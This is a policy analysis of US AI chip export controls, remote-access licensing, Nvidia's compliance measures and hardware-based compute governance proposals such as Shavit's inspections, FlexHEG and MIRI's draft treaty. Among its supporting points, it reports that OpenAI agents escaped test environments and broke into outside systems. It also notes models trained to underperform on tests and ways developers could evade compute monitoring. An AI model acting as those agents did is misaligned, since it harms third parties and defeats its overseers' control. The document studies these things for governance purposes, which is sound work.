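Export controls govern the movement of chips, and no chip moves when a customer in Shenzhen logs in to a server in Malaysia. The customer can train a model on chips it could not lawfully buy, and a location check will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia. The Commerce Department responded in November 2026 with an interim final rule, which an agency can bring into force before considering public comments. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule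 the first policy response to the scandal over Huang.

The defence bill would put a similar duty into statute. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. Commerce, which can withdraw its own rule, would need Congress to repeal that mandate. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Nvidia as saying that it applies the remote-access rules worldwide and backs efforts in Congress to give them a basis in law.

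Unlike the Chip Security Act's requirements, a licence for remote access depends on who uses the chip, so it could in principle apply to chips anywhere, including in US data centres. McGuire describes the licence without specifying where the chips must be. If the final rule covered chips in the United States, a cloud company in Virginia would need permission to serve certain foreign customers, but the rule would not limit what a US developer trained on neighbouring machines.

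### The White House plan and Nvidia's own requirement

The executive branch had favoured location checks since July 2025, when the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan recommended that the government explore new and existing location verification features in advanced chips to make sure that the chips are not in countries of concern. The recommendation was for government departments and created no duty for chip owners. Its aim of keeping chips out of certain countries is close to the purpose of the later versions of the Chip Security Act. Ripon Advance quotes Huizenga saying that his bill directly supports the plan.

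Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement for neoclouds outside the United States on 30 November 2026, before Congress acted and the day before Huang was due to face lawmakers. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites after shipment and has created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board. Bloomberg described the overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

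Nvidia's policy is narrower than the bill because it covers only Nvidia's chips and only companies that rent them out. A foreign developer that owns its cluster would fall outside it. The policy is stricter for the neoclouds it does cover, because they have to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, whereas the bill's June text would let Commerce accept an audit or a company's own assurance. Commerce might eventually approve Fleet Intelligence as a chip security mechanism, and many foreign neoclouds would then already have an approved mechanism.

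### Six cases

The table shows how the three sets of requirements apply in six situations. It uses the June wording of the Chip Security Act, and the entries on remote access depend on the detailed terms of the licence rule.

| Case | Chip Security Act | Remote-access licence | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US developer's cluster in Texas | Does not apply | Not aimed at the developer's own use | Does not apply |
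| The same developer's cluster in the Gulf or Norway | Applies; the developer's own statements may be enough | Not aimed at the developer's own use | Applies if a non-US neocloud runs the cluster |
| A French developer's cluster in France | Applies; its own statements count only if Commerce finds it reliable | Unlikely to matter for the developer's own use | Applies if a non-US neocloud runs the cluster |
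| A Chinese firm renting chips in Malaysia | Applies to the chips, but renting does not move them | Likely to apply | Applies if a non-US neocloud rents them out; shows where the chips are |
| A Chinese firm renting chips in the United States | Does not apply | May apply, if the rule extends to chips in the US | Does not apply to a US neocloud |
| A chip bought in the US and later smuggled abroad | Applies on export, but a smuggler will ignore it | No use once the buyer has the chip itself | Does not apply while the chip is in the US |

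If a US developer installed 20,000 Nvidia chips near Dallas and a French developer installed 20,000 identical ones near Paris, the two clusters could train the same model in the same time. Under the June text, Commerce would have to require a security mechanism for the chips near Paris, but the US company would have no obligations to Commerce for the chips near Dallas. The text contains no general exemption for US allies such as France. Commerce can vary its checks by region, however, so the French company might face lighter ones because of its government's good standing.

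The US company would lose its exemption if it built the second cluster in Norway. Its chips there would need a mechanism, as the French company's do in Paris, but it could offer its own statements without first persuading Commerce to put it on a list of reliable foreign entities. The same provision would cover a cluster in the Gulf, where Commerce might demand more if it saw a higher risk that chips would reach China.

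Location therefore accounts for most of the difference between the two developers, and nationality for a smaller part. Neither would lose any freedom to train, but the French company would have to prove something to a foreign government that its American rival does not have to prove at home.

The case of the Chinese firm in Malaysia is different because the chips can stay where the exporter promised while a customer in China uses their computing power. Under the June text, Commerce would look for mechanisms that reveal whether chips have been "illegally diverted or accessed", but the requirement that follows covers only diversion. A remote-access licence would fill this gap if the Malaysian company checked who its customers really were. Fleet Intelligence would confirm where the machines are, but not who the customers are.

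If the same Chinese firm rented chips in Oregon, the Chip Security Act would not apply because the chips would not have been exported. Only a remote-access rule that covered machines in the United States could require a licence. Of these measures, such a rule would come closest to regulating a US cluster, but a US developer renting from the same cloud provider might only face extra questions about its identity.

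A rule that takes effect only at export is weak against smuggling. A buyer in Texas can lawfully acquire a server with no mechanism in operation and fly it to Shenzhen under a false description. The Chip Security Act applies at that point, but only the smuggler is in a position to comply. Honest exporters would leave a record of audits or signed replies, whereas this server would have no approved foreign address to check its location against. Commerce has the power to look for exported chips, but it would first need a tip or a missing-server report to know that this one had left.

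## Proposals that would cover US developers' own clusters

Export rules don't cover the clusters that US developers build at home. Several researchers have proposed rules that would instead apply based on the size of a training run or the number of chips in one place. Under such rules, a cluster near Dallas would have the same duties as an identical one near Paris. None of these proposals is law. They differ in where they set the threshold, who could refuse permission, and whether the chip would block a forbidden run or only preserve evidence of it.

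### Shavit's scheme for checking training runs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is an early detailed proposal for letting governments find out whether anyone has used a large number of AI chips for a training run that broke agreed rules. Chinchilla is a language model that took about 6 × 10²³ operations to train. A government could check companies within its own borders, or countries could check each other under a treaty. A US developer might therefore face inspections by its own government even without a treaty.

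Shavit assumes a developer that would like to cheat but still wants to look honest. Refusing an inspection would itself count as a sign of guilt, as it does in a financial audit.

The scheme depends on governments keeping a register of who owns each data-centre AI chip, from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Shavit thought this feasible because, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make such chips. The system would not cover home computers.

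The chips themselves would keep a log. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip in a cluster holds a piece of the weights and updates it throughout training. At random moments, the firmware would briefly freeze the chip and save a copy of that piece to the owner's own storage. It would also compute the copy's hash and either store it in memory that only the firmware can write to or send it to a server that the inspectors trust. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in innocuous weights just before each snapshot. Chipmakers would sign only firmware that kept the log. Shavit notes that Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs.

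The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, containing the data in order, the settings and full copies of the weights at intervals. It would give inspectors only hashes of the transcript, which commit the developer to one account of the run without revealing trade secrets.

Inspectors would then choose chips at random from the register. A matching serial number would show that the owner had not secretly resold the chip. The inspectors would also read the stored hashes and look for physical signs of tampering. An owner who did not want inspectors in the data centre could remove the server's storage and send the server to a neutral site.

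Last, the developer would have to produce a transcript that accounts for each snapshot. The two sides would then repeat parts of the training on a trusted cluster. The results would match only approximately, because small hardware effects cause differences even when the same training is repeated faithfully. From a genuine transcript, the inspectors could determine the total computation, whether the data included code for cyberattacks, or how the finished model scored on a test of dangerous abilities. A government could use these facts to enforce a reporting duty, an approval requirement, mandatory safety measures or a ban.

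Forged transcripts are the hardest problem. Researchers had already devised a way for someone to prove that they trained a particular model, and others had found ways to fool it. Shavit's inspectors would have a harder job, because the developer knows what happened and might spend more on a forgery than the original run cost. It could, for example, declare one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would prevent this by making every run start from random numbers that inspectors can regenerate. Shavit had no provably secure test for forgeries in general, but the developer would have to commit to its transcript before knowing which tests the inspectors would apply.

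### How many chips inspectors would have to check

If a developer uses a tenth of its chips for an undeclared run, one random check has a 90 per cent chance of missing them. The chance that 30 checks all miss is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, so 30 checks have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of the chips.

The chip must also have logged a snapshot of the run. Shavit's worked figures assume that each chip logs one snapshot every ten days on average, so about 95 per cent of the chips would log at least one in 30 days. If a share *q* of the chips took part in the run and a share *r* of those hold a snapshot, the probability that at least one of *n* checks will find a snapshot is 1 − (1 − *qr*)ⁿ. With *q* at 0.1 and *r* at 0.95, that probability is about 95 per cent for 30 checks.

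These odds depend on the share of the fleet's chips used in the hidden run, so if that share is the same, 30 checks work as well for a fleet of 100,000 chips as for one of 1,000. But a run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger fleet. If the run used 10,000 chips out of a million, inspectors would need about 315 checks to reach 96 per cent.

Shavit calculates how many checks a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching training runs of different sizes in a fleet of 100,000 H100s. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ operations, would take about 24,000 checks, nearly a quarter of the fleet. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take 771, and one of 1.3 × 10²⁶ only 60. The method therefore needs the fewest checks for the largest runs, which are the ones frontier developers carry out.

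The inspections could also work worldwide. In Shavit's example of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. Twice as many chips would require twice as many inspectors.

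The calculation covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit, because a snapshot from the first half of such a run could also have come from a lawful run. A regulator could correct for this by halving the limit it uses in its checks.

Exempt chips would be a bigger gap. The same hardware runs climate models, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish that work from AI training. Until someone found one, owners would have to keep some chips outside the system, and inspectors could verify only the rest. A developer with 20,000 exempt H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations on them in about six days at peak speed. Ansari describes classifiers that recognise training from power use and network traffic, and these might narrow the gap where the data centre's operator cooperates. Shavit also warned that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features.

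This design would not stop a forbidden run while it was under way. The developer could start it and would probably face penalties a month or so after finishing. That may be enough for a US company whose assets and executives are within reach of US courts. A government that expected a dangerous model to do harm within days, or feared that someone would copy its weights, would want the chip to intervene sooner.

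### Tools aimed at frontier developers

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out a wider range of tools in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, based on a workshop held in August 2024. They say the mechanisms should target frontier development. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier, typically with more than 100,000 H100s and budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Governing them is therefore easier than governing thousands of start-ups and academics and, in the researchers' view, more desirable. Their three examples of frontier models come from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, so a scheme aimed at frontier development would make little sense if it left out US clusters.

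Their argument for government oversight also applies to US developers. Private companies do most AI development, and competition may push them to release models before properly assessing the risks. The researchers think public bodies are better placed to insist on safety standards, under rules that democratic countries have agreed on.

One of the tools would encrypt the traffic between chips. Only chips with the right keys could communicate, so a verifier could determine which chips belonged to a cluster. The encryption could also cap how many chips could work together, if the risks warranted it and regulations allowed it. Unlike a location check, a cap would limit what a developer could train.

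O'Gara and colleagues say governments and developers might adopt offline licensing if AI development became risky enough to justify it, or for chip owners they did not fully trust. Distrust of owners would mostly justify licences for chips abroad, and trusted US developers could expect to avoid them. The risk of AI development could justify requiring a licence for any company training a sufficiently dangerous model, including a US company. The researchers do not say how great the risk must be or who would judge it.

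O'Gara and colleagues also set no threshold in operations or chips, though they mention the US reporting rule, since revoked, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The tools they describe would give regulators a way to reach US developers. They want these tools ready in advance, since new hardware takes years to come to market, and would let governments and developers decide later whether to use them.

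### FlexHEG and rules that the chip enforces

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would let the chip act during a training run. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the design. The main component of FlexHEG is the guarantee processor, the sealed companion chip that would have access to all of the AI chip's traffic.

According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, guarantee processors across a cluster could combine their records and sign a statement that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, without revealing the exact figure. They could also enforce the limit. Another rule could require safety tests at intervals during training and halt the run if the model scored above a set capability level. The rule's effectiveness would depend on the quality of the test, and the paper describes catching a developer that has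 trained its model to underperform as a very difficult open problem.

The design doesn't specify who writes the rules. If the owner of a cluster in Texas wrote them, it could use the processor to prove claims to customers or rivals without giving up any freedom. If a US agency wrote them, the same hardware would enforce domestic regulation. A group of countries could also write them jointly, and the chips could then require several governments to approve a large training run.

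Whoever signs the firmware updates would have ongoing control over the chips. The designers suggest that the guarantee processor could block a chip that had not received an update in, say, three months, and that this interval could change with circumstances. A new limit could therefore reach all of a developer's chips within one update cycle, and a developer that rejected the update would eventually be unable to use them.

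The designers also propose protections for owners. The hardware and software would be open to inspection, so a developer could look for hidden functions. If someone broke the seal, the chip would erase its secret keys and perhaps disable itself permanently. The mechanism that does this would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The baseline rules they discuss include a maximum cluster size for small-scale users and a list of workloads that the chip would always allow.

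In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider building features into new chips, retrofitting equipment to existing chips, and changing only firmware or software. Retrofitting matters for covering US developers because they already own large numbers of chips. If only new chips had the mechanism, developers could keep training on their old chips until those became uncompetitive.

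FlexHEG has no threshold of its own, and its designers expect it to govern only frontier AI. They also expect US export controls and demand for better protection of model weights to bring in funding for much of the early engineering. Governments that wanted assurances from each other would set the rules later.

### Proposals for a worldwide limit

Three other proposals start from a limit on training that every participating country would apply to its own companies.

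Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that each large holding of chips have a custodian who reports how much computation the chips perform. The reports would go to an agency in the custodian's own country and to a new international agency modelled on the IAEA. Later, the hardware would send these reports directly to the international agency. Member countries would agree on limits that would have the force of law in each country. If better algorithms made it possible to train the same model with less computation, the agency could lower the limits. A US developer would answer first to the US government, which could not raise the limits on its own.

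*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a "Compute Pause Button". Some chips would carry a tamper-proof cap on total operations. Others would work only with a fixed set of other chips or would need a new licence, and the hardware could shut down a large cluster that exceeded its limit. These mechanisms are meant to make a prohibited training run technically difficult as well as illegal. The paper cites 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster as examples of existing thresholds.

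The paper's approach to revising the threshold is more original. It argues against using tests of dangerous abilities as the main trigger for a pause, because a test can miss a danger that nobody has thought of, but it suggests that tests could show when the threshold is out of date. If a developer reached a known level of performance with a third of the computation previously needed, an expert panel would have reason to lower the threshold. The paper recommends that regulators be able to do this quickly, as the European Commission can under the EU's AI Act without the full approval of the European Parliament.

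### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

The most detailed and restrictive proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that fears that superintelligent AI would lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote the full text of a treaty. It sets three numerical limits:

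- Nobody could carry out a new training run above 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and inspectors would monitor them.
- Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, together outside a monitored facility.

The ban on training would end frontier development as US companies now practise it. At peak speed, 100,000 H100s would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which MIRI's researchers describe as near-frontier models of 2025, took about four and five times that amount to train. Developers could keep running models they had already trained and could build specialised systems, such as software for self-driving cars, within the limits.

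An executive council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body would coordinate inspections, and both countries would also carry out their own checks. The council's inspectors and Chinese intelligence agencies would therefore have an interest in how US developers used their chips. The researchers acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead in AI under the treaty.

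The proposal would start before new hardware is available. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, because the researchers think remote methods are immature and easy to evade. For instance, an owner could decline to install new firmware. Once tamper-resistant mechanisms existed, developers would have more freedom to use their chips for permitted work and would face fewer inspections. These mechanisms would make a domestic limit more tolerable, but the limit could exist without them.

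Finding the chips would require a large operation inside the United States as well as abroad. Police and intelligence agencies would combine sales records, compulsory reports, power consumption data and tips from whistleblowers. Registering only new chips would not be enough, in the researchers' view, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The researchers also would not rely on owners to come forward. The United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

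Scher and colleagues would have treaty members use export controls only against countries outside the treaty, while the members' own developers would be subject to its limits on training. The researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, so they see little value in a limit that binds only US developers. They accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government had the will to sign such a treaty in 2025. Their staged version starts with less demanding steps to build confidence and transparency.

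Even a perfectly enforced limit on chips would weaken with time. The researchers cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take less than 4 × 10²², and eventually home computers might be enough. They would therefore also ban research that advances general AI or undermines verification. They believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for inspectors to interview.

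A ban on research would make the treaty cover a developer's staff as well as its machines. It is also the hardest part of the treaty to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to do so, using MIRI's draft as its model agreement. The paper leaves open exactly which research a treaty should prohibit, but one candidate is decentralised training, which could help a developer avoid detection by spreading a run over many sites. The paper lists several considerations, including the chips researchers need to test their ideas, the small number of human experts at the frontier, and the likely automation of AI research. If researchers have to test their ideas on monitored chips, the chip records could provide some evidence about the research.

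MIRI's researchers acknowledge that a state that tracks chips, approves training runs and interviews scientists could abuse those powers. They answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence, and that shared control, narrow legal powers and transparency would reduce the danger of abuse. Their answer depends on believing that superintelligence is near and that a few companies could build it. Someone who doubts either claim would see the proposal as accepting large, certain intrusions to protect against a remote risk.

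### Where the thresholds fall and who decides

| Proposal | Whose chips | Threshold | Who holds authority | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Any owner of data-centre AI chips | Set by the rule; cheapest to check for the largest runs | A national government, or an international body | Training that breaks the rule, through later detection |
| O'Gara and colleagues | A handful of frontier developers | None fixed | Governments, under rules agreed among democracies | Optional: cluster size, or use without a licence |
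| *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* | Any chip with a guarantee processor | Adjustable | Anyone from the owner to a group of states | Whatever the processor can check |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Large holdings in member countries | For members to agree | National agencies and an international one | Total computation |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Large clusters everywhere | Examples: 10²⁵ operations per run, 10²⁰ per second per cluster | A global regime, with an expert panel to revise limits | Training above the limit |
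| Scher and colleagues | Any group of more than 16 H100s | Approval above 10²² operations, ban above 10²⁴ | A council that starts with the US and China | Training, unmonitored clusters and some research |

Limits on training and on cluster size have to be consistent with each other, and some of the figures in circulation are not. A speed of 10²⁰ operations per second corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, but 1,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in less than four months at peak speed. If a regulator monitored only clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, a developer could exceed a training limit of 10²⁵ operations by running a smaller, unmonitored cluster for long enough.

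MIRI's figure of 16 chips avoids this. At peak speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so an unmonitored group could at most do some training without the required approval. But 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a university department or start-up could afford. The strictest proposals for US frontier developers would therefore also affect many US organisations far from the frontier. A regulator that followed O'Gara and colleagues' focus on a few companies would spare those organisations, but it would have to trust that nobody was training a large model slowly on a small cluster.

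### Foster's plan for operating licences

Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he intends to introduce stricter legislation in the new year, which might bring part of this into US law. According to the summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the bill would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and a chip could not connect without a valid licence.

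The boot lock he described to Reuters in May 2025 was more clearly limited to exported chips, because it depended on export licences. A US developer using its chips at home needs no such licence, so the lock would have given Washington no new control over the developer's work. The 2026 plan, as reported, concerns a licence to *operate* a chip, which could apply to a company in Texas as well as one in Malaysia.

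That wording allows for domestic coverage but does not establish it. Neither Newsroom America nor Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports Foster as saying whether chips in the United States would need licences. In the same interview, Foster predicted political pressure on companies to do a good job of "the geographic validation of where the chip actually is", which suggests that smuggling is still his main concern. The meaning of "connect" is also unclear. If it means joining other chips, an unlicensed GPU could start up but could not take part in frontier training.

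Foster's earlier remarks are mixed on whether chip mechanisms would bind US developers or only exported chips. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk from soon after the Chip Security Act's introduction, he described a licence that a chip's owner might renew every six months. Each time the chip started, it would check the licence against a trusted timer and boot only if the licence was still valid. He said such licences would certainly be necessary in countries with "intermediate levels of trust", and contrasted Google in the United States, which one could more or less trust, with companies setting up in Malaysia. These comments describe a plan for exported chips.

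But he then gave an American example. He said most people expect that owners of large arrays of chips will have to report how they use them. If Elon Musk decided to stop reporting, officials could raise the matter when his licence next came up for renewal. The example makes sense only if a US developer needs a licence too. Foster said his ultimate aim was international AI safety conferences that would discuss the conditions for a licence to operate GPUs. The talk suggests that he sees export licences as a start and would like the system to cover US developers eventually, but it does not show what his next bill will contain.

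Foster does not want the US president alone to decide who gets a licence. He suggested dividing the signing key among six countries that control essential parts of the chip supply chain, so that any four could issue a licence. If the system covered US clusters and the United States was one of the six, a developer in Texas would still need the agreement of at least three foreign governments even with US approval, and any three governments could block the licence. Congress would probably find that harder to accept than the licence requirement itself.

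A six-month licence would also give regulators only coarse control over training. At peak speed, 100,000 H100s could complete about 15 runs of 10²⁶ operations between renewals. Each renewal would give regulators leverage over a developer that broke its promises, but the licence could not stop a particular run unless it also limited the amount of computation, as Petrie's design does, or the type of training.

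Foster described the study in the original Chip Security Act as covering time-limited licences. Later drafts narrowed that study, so a separate bill may now be his best way to pursue them. Such a bill would cover a cluster in Texas as soon as it took effect if it required a licence to operate any GPU above a certain performance, but not if it required licences only for exported GPUs.

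## Whether export-only mechanisms make AI safer

Foster has yet to introduce a licensing bill, so the chip measures closest to becoming law cover only exported chips. A sceptic could argue in four steps that such measures do little for AI safety:

1. Developers train the most capable models mostly on clusters in the United States.
2. The gravest risks come from the most capable models, whoever owns them.
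3. A mechanism that is absent from a cluster cannot limit what anyone trains there.
4. Mechanisms in exported chips alone therefore do little directly about the gravest risks.

AI safety here means preventing serious harm from AI systems or from people who misuse them. Keeping chips from a rival army is a separate aim, though the two overlap if the army would use the chips to build dangerous models. The word "directly" allows for indirect benefits, and most replies to the sceptic depend on those benefits.

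### Where the chips and the best models are

The United States has roughly five to ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. The Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* gives the US 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15 per cent. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives 77 and 12 per cent. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put the ratio at seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026). Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at nine to one, and Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) puts it at ten to one.

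National totals can mislead, because a US company may own chips in Norway and a Chinese one may rent chips in Malaysia. The largest sites are easier to assign to a country. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Anthropic and Amazon's site in Indiana, Microsoft's in Atlanta and Meta's in Ohio have each been the largest in that time.

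China's largest sites are much smaller. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the power capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from the cooling equipment in satellite images. It then uses estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside. Three buildings appeared to be running, with about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90 per cent confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000).

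By the central estimate, the Horinger campus has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. At the top of the range, it would have about an eighth. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

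Horinger is still large enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks at peak speed, compared with about a day for Colossus 2. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national chip totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one developer. On its evidence, China had enough to match US training runs on about 100,000 GPUs and might keep pace with runs on 300,000 to 500,000. If training runs keep growing at their current rate, however, a single frontier model will need millions of GPUs by 2030, and a chip shortage would then matter more.

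The gap between models is harder to measure. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines benchmark results, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Wang puts the US lead at six to nine months.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, found that the gap had "effectively closed", that the two countries' models had traded the lead since early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026). A small difference in score can take months to close, which may explain part of the disagreement, but the two sources also differ over which country has led.

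The claim about location therefore holds well for chips but less well for models. It could weaken if US developers moved their largest training runs to the Gulf or Norway, though the Chip Security Act would not limit what they trained there either.

### Whether the leading models are the most dangerous

New dangers tend to appear first in the most capable models. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that frontier models acquire new abilities in ways that are hard to predict, which makes them harder to keep safe.

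Recent incidents involving a leading US developer support this. Parrack recounts that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They also took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and entered a non-public Australian Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

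Some dangers depend on what a model can do, whether or not a better one exists. Suppose a US developer finds in testing that its new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and blocks such requests. Seven months later, a competitor builds a model with the same ability and publishes its weights. Anyone can now download that model and remove its safeguards, which makes it more dangerous than the American one even though more capable models exist by then.

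This may happen after only a short delay. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. A less capable model can pose a graver risk than a more capable one if its developer takes less care, so the sceptic's claim that the gravest risks come from the most capable models is too strong.

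That correction helps the case for export mechanisms only where they can slow the careless developer. They can't slow a careless developer in the United States, and US companies publish weights too, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120B.

Export-only mechanisms cannot directly limit US clusters, because the chips in those clusters would not have them, and their indirect effects on US clusters might even work against caution. The Center for AI Safety argues that every chip sold to an adversary means one less for American firms. If that is right, a chip that smugglers fail to obtain may end up in a US cluster, where no chip mechanism limits its use.

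### What each scope could do about four risks

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot easily stop it. Location checks on chips, whether exported or in US data centres, would not have prevented the OpenAI incidents, because the agents' misbehaviour did not require anyone to move a chip.

A universal limit on training could stop a developer from building a model above a set size, but it would not prevent a smaller model from escaping its test environment. An operating licence would be more useful after an incident, because the issuer could refuse to renew it until the developer had fixed its security. OpenAI paused training and scrapped a release after its own failures, so the power to refuse renewal would matter most with a company that would not stop.

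Stronger export mechanisms could reduce the number of places where control might fail. CNAS describes a design that would cap the size of clusters buyers could build from exported chips, and the exporter could update the cap as training methods changed. The Chip Security Act doesn't require such a cap, and the cap wouldn't affect the largest US clusters.

Export mechanisms mostly cannot prevent customers from misusing AI models. A criminal in any country can ask a model running in Texas to help plan a cyberattack without any chip crossing a border. If the model runs on exported chips in an approved data centre, the chips will still pass the location check.

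Universal mechanisms would help less with misuse than with training. Workload verification might distinguish training from answering requests, but harmful and harmless requests look much alike at the chip level. Attestation might show that a data centre was running an approved version of a model with its filters in place. The developer would still have to make the filters work and identify suspicious customers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) suggests controlling which requests a model will answer, at what scale and for whom, and checking who uses frontier systems through the cloud. Those controls apply to the service, so they need no new chip features.

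Export mechanisms are most clearly useful against a hostile state. The Center for AI Safety cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. If all of them were as fast as an H100, they would have more computing capacity than Epoch AI's central estimate for Horinger, and in a single cluster they could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over eight days at peak speed. The smuggled chips actually go to many buyers, but a mechanism that exposed most shipments would still remove a substantial source of computing power.

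Universal coverage would also help catch chips smuggled out of the United States, but it would not stop a hostile state from using chips it makes itself. Preventing this would require the state to accept inspections under a treaty.

Smuggling is also only one way Chinese developers have used US technology. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) lists two others: renting Nvidia chips in data centres just outside China, and training their own models on the answers of US models (distillation). A location check does not detect either.

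Another country could skip training a model by stealing its weights. Export mechanisms do not protect weights in a US data centre, though a thief with fewer chips could run fewer copies of the stolen model. Universal location checks would not protect the weights either, because a thief can copy a file without moving a chip.

According to CNAS, research on making chip mechanisms resist attack would also help US labs guard their weights, since much of the threat is the same. Developers have their own reasons to buy such protection, so they might adopt it without a mandate. A mandate would still matter if a company judged that securing its weights would cost more than it would likely lose from a theft, even though the public might lose much more.

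### Whether a lead would buy caution

Supporters of export controls can accept much of this and reply that US developers will be more careful if their rivals are further behind. A company with a competitor close behind it has a reason to cut safety tests short. If fewer chips reach the competitor, the company can spend longer on testing.

Parrack develops this reply with figures. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the computation labs use for it, while continuing to deploy AI. A leading US lab has about 3.5 times the computing capacity of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this advantage makes the US lab's research about 1.9 times as fast (close to the square root of 3.5) when the two labs' models are equally capable, because doubling the number of chips does not double the pace of research. The US lab could match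 the Chinese lab's speed with about 29 per cent of its capacity and use the rest for safety, security or customers.

If smuggling doubled the Chinese lab's capacity, the ratio would fall to 1.75, and by the square-root rule the US lab's research would be only about 1.3 times as fast as the Chinese lab's. The US lab would have much less room to slow down. Pooling chips from several Chinese companies would have a similar effect.

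The US would also keep an advantage in running models. If China has one unit of computing capacity and the US has nine, and each uses half a unit for research, the US has 8.5 units left for other work and China has 0.5. The US could then deploy 17 times as much AI. Parrack's case for pacing relies more on this gap than on the US models' lead of a few months.

Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, also expects that keeping the US lead would help diplomacy. It describes two scenarios for 2028 and considers successful engagement with China on safety more likely in the one where the United States has tightened export controls and kept its computing advantage. Hal Brands writes in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* that a country considering a pause needs to get serious about reciprocal Chinese restraint.

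A lead allows developers to be cautious, but they may use it to go faster instead. US companies already have several times China's computing capacity, and they have used it to build ever larger sites. The OpenAI incidents happened while US companies had this lead. In 2026, Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for pacing frontier development, which suggests they did not expect the existing lead to slow it by itself.

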